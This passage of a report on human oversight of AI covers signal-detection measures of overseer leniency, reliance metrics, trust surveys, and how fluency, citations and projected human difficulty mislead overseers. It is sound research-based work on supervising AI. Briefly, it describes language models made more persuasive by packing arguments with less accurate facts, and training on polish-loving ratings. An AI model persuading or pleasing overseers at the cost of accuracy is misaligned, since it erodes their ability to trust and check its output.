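An overseer may accept many wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they are lenient. Signal detection theory separates these causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Peh and colleagues apply it to tests of how well people check AI work.

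The theory treats each answer as giving the overseer some impression of quality. Right answers tend to make a better impression, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the overseer accepts any answer above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

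d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The overseer tends to accept answers if c is negative and to reject them if c is positive.

The overseer who accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.12 and a c of −1.08. A stricter overseer with the same d′ and a c of 0 would accept 71% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones. Training the first overseer to spot errors would raise d′, but telling them to be more careful might only change c.

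Whether the lenient or the strict overseer does better depends on the system and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the lenient overseer accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones in every 100. The strict overseer accepts about 6 wrong answers and rejects 23 right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the lenient overseer does better, with 18 mistakes to 29. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the strict overseer does better, with about 46 units of harm to 60. The best criterion therefore becomes more lenient as the system improves and stricter as the harm from a missed error grows.

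These formulas fail when an overseer accepts all or none of a set of answers, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. The formulas also assume that the overseer's impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally, and a single pair of acceptance rates isn't enough to confirm this. Like AUC, a pooled d′ can reflect the overseer's ability to tell tasks apart instead of their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

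### When the overseer has an answer first

Acceptance rates don't show whether the system influenced the overseer. A pharmacist who accepts the system's dose may have already calculated the same one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. A researcher can then calculate how often people with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong.

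*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When people disagreed with AI advice that was right, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so people would have done better by always deferring to it than by choosing for themselves, which by these figures made them right in about 52%. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they were too reluctant to change their minds. It is therefore not safe to assume that every group of overseers relies on AI too much.

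Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide this kind of loss into two parts. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. Reliance loss comes from following it too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, half about recall and half about judgment. The AI is right on 90% of the recall questions and 30% of the judgment questions, and the overseer is right on the rest. The best policy is to follow the AI on recall and ignore it on judgment, which gives 80 right answers. An overseer who follows it 70% of the time on both kinds gets 54. Following it equally often, but on all 50 recall questions and only 20 judgment questions, would have given 72. So 8 of the 26 lost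 answers come from relying on the AI too much, and 18 from failing to distinguish recall from judgment.

Always following the AI would have given 60 right answers, so good discrimination could add at most 20. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by this amount, which gives 0.4 and 0.9 here, so that researchers can compare experiments with different room for improvement. The method requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information, which is much harder to make for a frail patient's treatment than for a yes-or-no question.

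Asking overseers for their own answer first also changes the task. An overseer who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, while one who sees the AI's diagnosis first may never form an independent view. Testers should use the order that overseers will follow at work, even if that rules out some measures.

### Why questionnaires do not replace behavior

Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these tests, but people who report more trust don't reliably depend on a machine more. Patton (2023) collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or followed its advice, in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. The average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behavior. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from a study of six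 people.

Trust ratings can also exaggerate how much behavior has changed. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as people's dependence on it. A manager who surveyed staff about their trust in a system after an upgrade could therefore overestimate how much more they relied on it.

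These correlations compare different people, who may use the same rating scale differently and have different workloads. They are compatible with the strong link Chiatti and colleagues found between changes in a person's trust and their willingness to delegate. A questionnaire may therefore be more useful for tracking one overseer over time than for deciding which of two overseers relies too much on a system.

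The questionnaires used to measure trust may also be flawed. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used one, which dates from 2000, on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. It is supposed to measure a single quality, but the replies were better explained by two, trust and distrust. A single total score could therefore be the same for someone who feels a little of both and someone who feels a lot of both.

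Even a perfect questionnaire about general trust would not show whether the overseer accepts the right answers. Testers can't rely only on the overseer's behavior either. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that behavior is a poor measure of trust as an attitude, and a tester who wants to know why an overseer rejects good advice will usually have to ask them.

### Designing the test

A tester should report results separately for each type of task and include enough right and wrong answers for each. A random sample of 100 recall answers from a model that is 95% accurate will contain about five wrong ones. If the overseer accepts three of them, the true acceptance rate for wrong answers could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The test should therefore include a higher proportion of wrong answers than the overseer would see at work.

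The report should then state the share of wrong answers in the test. With that share and the two acceptance rates, a reader can estimate false trust for a system of any accuracy. But the estimate assumes that overseers behave the same way when errors are rarer, and they may not. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people searching for particular targets missed a larger share of them when the targets were rare. If the same is true of AI errors, overseers will look more vigilant in a test with 50% wrong answers than they are with a system that is 95% right. This is one reason to also plant a few known errors in live work.

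Finally, the tester should record whether overseers could check each answer themselves, because an average over answers they could and couldn't check would not describe either group accurately. Palod and colleagues asked participants about this before showing them the AI's answer. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, with false trust of 29%. On problems participants said they could not solve, they judged it correctly 47% of the time, with false trust of 54%.

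A tester should ask overseers whether they could have worked out each answer without the model, and whether they had time to do so, rather than ask how well they know the subject. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.58 for everyone else. A pharmacist's general expertise is similarly weak evidence that they can check a particular recommendation.

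## How fluent and detailed answers raise perceived competence

When overseers can't check an answer, they may judge it by how it reads. Text that is easy to read tends to seem truer, and its author tends to seem more able. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to take in. Fluency depends on the reader as well as the text, so a paragraph about drug metabolism feels easier to a pharmacist than to most patients. Language models write clear, well-organized prose on almost any subject, so their answers are usually easy to read even when they are wrong.

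### Ease of processing and judgments of truth

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on repetition. In a 1977 study by Hasher and colleagues, participants heard forty statements. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as one that dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947. In a second session they heard twenty of those statements again, along with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true.

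Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe two ways repetition can make a statement seem true. People may remember hearing the statement before and treat that as support for it, or they may not remember it but find it easier to process the second time and take the ease as a sign of truth. A 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues is evidence for the second route. Participants heard statements from a man and a woman, and learned that everything one of them said was true and everything the other said was false. They later rated the unreliable speaker's statements as truer than new ones, apparently because they had forgotten who said what but the statements still felt familiar.

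A statement may seem truer simply because it is easier to take in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in, such as "Osorno is in Chile". The students judged statements true more often when the text was red or blue, which stood out against the white background, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. A year later, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people thought sayings were more accurate when they rhymed. For example, "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

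The repetition effect has held up much better than the effect of color. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The effect is small and varied considerably between studies, but its plausible range of 0.30 to 0.44 is well above zero.

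In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments on color contrast to follow up a 2008 report that easily read statements seem especially true when they come after a run of harder ones. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer, even when the contrast changed unexpectedly. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier studies, the effect of color contrast on truth judgments looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

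The case that ease alone creates belief is therefore weaker than the case that repetition does. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but unlike color, it can also leave a memory of having seen the statement before. Overseers should probably worry more about stock sentences than about attractive typography in a chat window. If a model adds the same line about blood pressure targets to twenty patients' charts, the line may seem well established to the pharmacist by the twentieth, even if the pharmacist has never looked it up.

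Ease of reading can also affect how hard a task seems. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (2017), a review of 30 experiments and ten earlier reviews, includes a study by Song and Schwarz in which people read instructions for an exercise. Those who read them in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. By analogy, a pharmacist who reads a smooth account of a difficult treatment decision might conclude that the decision was easy and needs little checking. This is a guess, and the font effect it depends on may prove as fragile as the color effect.

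### Wording and the author's apparent intelligence

Fluency can also affect what readers think of an author. In one experiment from his 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in applicants' essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. In another, people read one of two translations of the same passage by Descartes, and those who read the more complicated one rated the author as less intelligent.

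Replacing words with longer synonyms often makes writing worse, so readers of the essays may have recognized bad prose. The Descartes experiment is harder to explain that way, because both versions were real translations. Oppenheimer also found that a hard-to-read font lowered ratings of the author, but the later trouble with color contrast is a reason for caution about that result.

In his last experiment, the most relevant to AI, readers who could see that a page was hard to read because the printer was low on toner no longer held the difficulty against the author. They even overcompensated and rated the author as more intelligent. People can discount fluency when its cause is obvious and irrelevant to what they are judging, but they may discount it too much. An overseer who knows that a model writes well about everything has a similar reason to ignore its polish, though that reason is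 less obvious than a faded page.

A 1973 study by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly seems to show that good delivery can make up for a total lack of content. They coached an actor to give a lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. They then introduced him to groups of educators and mental health professionals as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. The audiences rated his lecture well, and Naftulin and colleagues concluded that a skilled speaker could seduce people into believing they had learned something.

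The high ratings don't establish that the students believed they had learned much. In a 2014 study, Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated the lecture highly. But when Peer and Babad asked directly whether they had learned anything, the students' answers didn't support the idea of seduction, because they had enjoyed the lecture without believing that it taught them much.

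A tester who asks overseers whether a model's answer is "good" could repeat the mistake made in the 1973 study, because an overseer may take "good" to mean pleasant to read. A better question is "Would you give this patient the extra tablet?"

### Conversational style and false health advice

Studies of colors, fonts and lectures provide only indirect evidence about chatbots. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026) tested how conversational style affected people who were getting false information from an AI system.

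In one study, 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and got an answer containing misinformation, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of the misinformation was blatant, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated how credible they found the chatbot.

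Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions for checking the answer:

- no way to check it
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before going on.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news release, that people trusted chatbot answers more when they were more conversational, even though those answers were just as false. A warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

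People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking lowers trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone assigned to it had to click. It would also reach the half of users who ignore an optional button, but it would add a step to every answer.

A bigger limitation for measuring calibration is that every participant received misinformation, so any fall in trust counted as an improvement. A tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as good as one that helped them recognize false claims. To tell the two apart, a tester would need to include some correct health advice.

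It is also unclear why the conversational style worked. In the journal paper, Liao and Sundar report that it suppressed the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. But in an earlier conference summary of what appears to be the same experiment, they attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone instead of something. The two explanations are plausible and compatible.

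The belief that a machine can't make subjective judgments is too sweeping, but it gives an overseer like the pharmacist some protection against poor advice about a frail patient. If the journal paper's explanation is right, a friendly style would weaken that protection without improving the advice.

A chatbot's politeness can make people less susceptible to its false answers. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found this effect in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, where people took a difficult quiz. Politeness is only one part of conversational style, and people taking a quiz may read more critically than people trying out a health assistant. Still, the result is a good reason to test a system with the tone it will use in practice.

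### Detail and citations

Dense information can be very persuasive, even though detail often makes text harder to read. A page full of doses, dates and trial names is less fluent than a short recommendation, so fluency alone doesn't explain why such a page can convince readers.

The largest study of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Some instructions made the models up to 27% more persuasive, and the most effective was to fill their arguments with facts and evidence.

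Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to focus on providing information.

Suppose a model gives a short answer with ten claims, 78% of them true, and a longer answer with 25 claims, 62% of them true. The short answer has about eight true claims and two false ones, while the longer one has fifteen or sixteen true claims and nine or ten false ones. A reader who recognizes true claims more easily than false ones will find about twice as much to be impressed by in the longer answer, even though it is less accurate.

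The study, however, is better evidence that detail changes opinions than that it makes people think more highly of the system. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after reading twelve arguments may have no view on whether the model is clever, and changing their mind is reasonable if the evidence is true. Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors is closer to the overseer's situation.

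Citations add detail that readers can take as evidence without reading it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Participants asked questions and received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

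The last finding has the same weakness as the optional button in the health experiment, because people may check when they already have doubts. The effect of the random citations doesn't have this problem. Random citations don't support the answer, so the extra trust must have come from their presence alone. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) likewise found that links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented.

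A pharmacist can find it hard to tell a relevant citation from an irrelevant one. The recommendation to give the 88-year-old woman another tablet cited a real guideline accurately. But if the guideline's target comes from trials of younger, healthier people, the citation supports the target but is little help in deciding whether this patient should try to reach it. The pharmacist could open the link to confirm that the guideline exists and the number is right, but would also have to ask whom the guideline was for.

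### When fluency and detail are good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in treating fluency as a sign of truth as long as most of the statements they encounter are true. People usually say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones. The Great Pyramid, for example, has only one actual height, so people are likely to hear that figure more often than any particular wrong one.

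They illustrate the argument with 100 familiar statements, 90 of which are true. A person who judges 60% of familiar statements to be true, regardless of whether they are, will accept 54 true statements and reject 4 false ones. That person will be right 58 times out of 100, which is better than guessing. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which giving repeated statements more credence makes beliefs more accurate if the source is credible but sometimes wrong. A colleague who occasionally misspeaks is unlikely to make the same slip twice, so hearing the same statement again is some evidence that the colleague meant it.

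But Reber and Unkelbach set a low standard for a useful cue. For their calculation, they assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, which would make a fluent statement no more likely to be true than any other statement a person has met. Trusting fluent statements then beats chance only because most of the statements the person has met are true. An overseer already knows that most of a good system's answers are right, and needs help finding the ones that aren't.

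For that purpose, what matters is whether right answers are fluent more often than wrong ones:

odds that a fluent answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that are fluent / share of wrong answers that are fluent)

Suppose trainee pharmacists write reports that are right 70% of the time. If 80% of the right reports and 40% of the wrong ones are well written, a well-written report has an 82% chance of being right and a badly written one has a 44% chance. A supervisor therefore has good reason to trust the well-written reports more.

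Suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time, but 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong answers are well written. The last term in the formula is then 1, so a well-written answer has a 70% chance of being right. A supervisor who applies the habit learned from trainees will overestimate the chance of being right by 12 percentage points for almost every answer.

Judging competence by fluency and detail works with trainees because writing well about a subject usually takes some understanding of it. A trainee who doesn't understand how two drugs interact will often misuse a term or leave out a step. A trainee also has to find a paper before citing it, and risks embarrassment if a supervisor finds that the citation is wrong. A language model can produce a polished paragraph or a plausible reference with almost no extra effort, so neither is strong evidence of how well it understands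 the case. If developers also train it on ratings from people who like polish, later versions may become more polished without becoming more accurate.

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots present a new problem partly because the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources do not carry over well.

Detail remains more useful than polish for judging competence, because an overseer can check it. Saying that a drug "may affect blood pressure" is nearly impossible to get wrong, while saying that it lowers the reading by 10 points within two hours is easy to test. Precise claims are therefore useful to an overseer who looks some of them up, but precision alone is weak evidence that they are true.

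A tester can measure how well fluency and detail indicate that a particular system's answers are right, using only the marked answers from its capability profile. The tester can compare the length, number of citations and readability of right and wrong answers, and calculate an AUC for each feature, as for confidence. If length has an AUC of 0.5, overseers should ignore it. If wrong answers tend to be longer, overseers should take extra care with long answers.

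People can change how they interpret fluency. In a 2007 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Unkelbach first showed participants statements they knew to be true or false, with color contrast making some easier to read than others. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. This group later judged unfamiliar statements more likely to be true when they were hard to read. The effect carried over to repetition, making participants more doubtful of statements they had seen before.

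Most overseers would be wrong to distrust an answer because it is fluent. If a model writes its right and wrong answers equally well, fluency doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. A pharmacist who starts to doubt every well-written answer after being misled by one will reject good advice.

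## How people infer reasoning ability from knowledge

Fluency and detail affect how overseers judge a single answer. Overseers also use the answers they have checked to predict how a system will do on other tasks. The pharmacist in the opening example came to trust the advice about a frail patient in this way. That inference would have been fairly safe with a human colleague, because people who know a lot tend to reason well too.

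### Knowledge and reasoning in people

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence from fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to understand and use knowledge gained through education and experience, while fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when that knowledge isn't enough. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, the distinction goes back to Raymond Cattell, and most intelligence tests now score both.

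Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined 60 articles that reported correlations among broad mental abilities like these. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one ability predicts the other perfectly, the average correlation was between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. This average covers many pairs of abilities, so the correlation between knowledge and reasoning could be somewhat higher or lower.

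The correlation determines how much someone's knowledge says about their reasoning:

expected reasoning = correlation × knowledge

Suppose a job applicant's knowledge is two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98% of people. If the correlation between knowledge and reasoning ability is 0.7, the best guess is that their reasoning is 1.4 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 92% of people. If the correlation is 0.2, the best guess is 0.4 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 66%.

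The risk that the applicant reasons worse than the average person differs even more. If both abilities follow bell curves, that risk is less than 3% when the correlation is 0.7 and 34% when it is 0.2. An employer could reasonably skip the reasoning test at 0.7 but not at 0.2.

These correlations describe differences between people and may not hold for AI systems. People who reason well probably learn faster and make more sense of what they read, so their knowledge comes partly from their reasoning. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so it can know a great deal and still reason worse than a person with the same knowledge would. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, larger models consistently knew more than smaller ones but were not as consistently better at reasoning.

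A model can know the definition of a concept without being able to apply it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that defines "metaphor" correctly but can't reliably tell which texts contain one. Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern "potemkin understanding" in 2025. When a student defines a concept well, a teacher can usually expect the student to recognize examples of it.

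### Generalizing from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalize about language models. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that links what people have seen a model do to what they expect of it elsewhere.

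They collected 18,972 of these generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. One benchmark consists of factual questions on subjects such as law and literature, and the other tests abilities such as reasoning. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change participants' beliefs, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and mostly showed participants those pairs. They retrained it after each of seven rounds.

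In a final test on 492 new question pairs, BERT predicted which pairs changed people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People's generalizations are therefore fairly predictable, and much of the pattern depends on what the questions are about.

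For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a TV sitcom would probably not affect their expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs in 46% of cases and right answers in 32%. Both percentages are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, because BERT was trained mainly on pairs selected to change beliefs. But the participants' own replies also showed that wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones.

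People who are good at one subject are usually good at related ones, but this may not be true of a model. A pharmacist may expect a model that knows drug interactions to give good advice about blood pressure, because both are part of pharmacy.

Vafa and colleagues describe a very similar failure. After seeing a correct answer to a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, participants became more confident that the model could say which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In one scenario the narrator stabs someone, and in the other a parent takes away a child's games for skipping school. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, answered the Hume question correctly but got the scenario question wrong. Vafa and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it is not evidence of how common such failures are.

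### Why a more capable model can do worse

A more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. After trying both, a user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but assume that the second can do any math, and so give it single-variable calculus problems it can't solve.

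Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The user asks the narrow model 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The user asks the broader model all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 67%, even though it can do everything the narrow model can. Because the broader model gives 100 more right answers, the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is often true in medicine.

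Vafa and colleagues then compared the answers of eight real models with what people would expect, using BERT's predictions in place of new participants. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest score, 0.466. They also tried counting wrong answers 99 times as heavily, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right. With this weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

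The reversal is weak evidence that people generalize worse about more capable models, because the gap is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. With such a heavy weight on wrong answers, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it will get wrong. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 imply that people would be a little over 60% confident that each model tested would answer those questions correctly. The more important finding is that people were bad at anticipating any model's errors.

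All eight models are now obsolete. People's expectations may also have changed as they learned more about AI, which Vafa and colleagues give as a reason to repeat the survey over time.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People also consider how hard a task is. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, which they call human projection. Their theory begins with how people assess each other. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a new student is strong or weak at math, and knows how often each type of student solves easy and hard problems:

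| What the student does | Strong student | Weak student | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 1.2 times more likely to be strong |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 15% | 4 times more likely to be strong |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 10 times more likely to be weak |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 85% | 2.1 times more likely to be weak |

Hard successes and easy failures reveal the most about the student. The same reasoning works for an AI system only if the teacher knows what is hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people instead mix in what is hard for humans:

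perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, a person correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI, and when it is 1, they assume that tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as they are for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 82% correctly and did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy.

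The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest. Another 222, who predicted a random person's performance, gave about 85% and 30%. Participants therefore expected questions that are harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, though with a smaller drop in performance. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

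Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had answered one other question correctly. A correct answer raised their confidence more if the question was hard, and a wrong answer lowered it more if the question was easy. Difficulty mattered about twice as much for correct answers as for wrong ones.

People could be so impressed by a model's wide knowledge because they project their own difficulties onto it. Few pharmacists can name a rare drug interaction from memory, so when a model does, they may assume the task was hard and infer great ability. But for a model trained on the reference books, recalling the interaction may be one of the easiest parts of the job.

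### Using AI for everything or nothing

People who judge AI by a single level of ability will find it hard to use AI for some tasks and not others. In their model, Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who judges AI entirely this way, which they call complete projection, never settles on using it for only one of two kinds of task. If the AI beats people at one kind, the person concludes that it has more ability than people and expects it to beat them at the other.

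An experiment with 117 people tested a weaker version of this prediction. Participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a random human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

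Dreyfuss and Raux showed half of the participants an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. They showed the others a "black box" described without any human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample because they think many participants in the earlier one misjudged which problems people found hard. The benefit of removing humanlike features may therefore depend on overseers knowing which tasks people do well.

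### Undertrust after a silly mistake

Projection also leads people to dismiss good systems. In an interview in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux gives the example of an AI that can solve some of the world's hardest math problems but miscounts the letter R in "strawberry". People would expect very little of a person who made that mistake.

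Suppose a pharmacist sees a model miscount the letters in "ciprofloxacin" and starts ignoring its drug interaction warnings, 95% of which are right. For every 100 warnings ignored, the pharmacist will avoid five false alarms and miss 95 real interactions. The counting error was poor evidence of how accurate the warnings were.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this kind of undertrust with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat. Discussing the best brand of baby food would be a stranger failure.

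In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read five real conversations with Dewey. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that came from misunderstandings a reasonable person might have, and the rest saw useless answers that came from stranger misunderstandings. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

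The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable mistakes did, and lowered their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of participants who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) used Dewey. These numbers are so small that they are weak evidence of an effect on actual use.

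Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that its stranger mistakes were no worse a sign of its overall quality than its other mistakes. That is plausible for a system that matches pieces of text, but in another system a bizarre answer could indicate a fault, such as a broken search tool. An overseer should find out what caused the mistake before deciding how much less to trust the system.

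Strange mistakes are also easier to catch. A parent who asks about car seats will reject advice about baby food but might accept advice about the wrong type of car seat. The errors that lower trust most can therefore be the least dangerous when an overseer reads each answer.

Raux suggests that when training models, developers could take account of how much different errors damage trust. This would reduce undertrust, but it could increase overtrust. If developers removed silly mistakes but not errors in difficult judgments, overseers would lose a warning that the system's abilities are uneven.

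Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. Most users know little about how an AI system works, so human difficulty is a reasonable starting point when they have no better information. Someone who learned about every task separately would avoid false generalizations but need much more evidence before using the system.

### When signs of ability have little effect

Some displays of ability hardly change what people think of a system. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. Participants read a post about COVID-19 vaccines alongside a panel from an AI assistant. Some panels only summarized the post, while others also added topic tags and a fact-check. Half of the participants also saw a brief rationale for the assistant's output.

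The rationale had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed to participants (standardized effect −0.018). Showing three functions made the assistant seem more versatile (0.402) but only slightly more intelligent (0.128). The latter effect was no longer statistically significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

The experiment found that adding functions had at most a small effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed. Participants' ratings of its versatility and intelligence were much more strongly associated (0.595), but people who like an assistant may rate it highly on everything. A survey that only compared these ratings could therefore have suggested a much larger effect.

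The study gives good reason not to assume that every sign of ability raises trust in reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the theory of projection, which concerns what people learn from successes and failures. Participants saw the assistant only once and had little chance to test it, and people do not find tagging a post hard. About a quarter of those who got the rationale said they had not seen one. Participants also rated general qualities such as competence, rather than predicting how well the assistant would do on another task.

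### Whether experience corrects the inference

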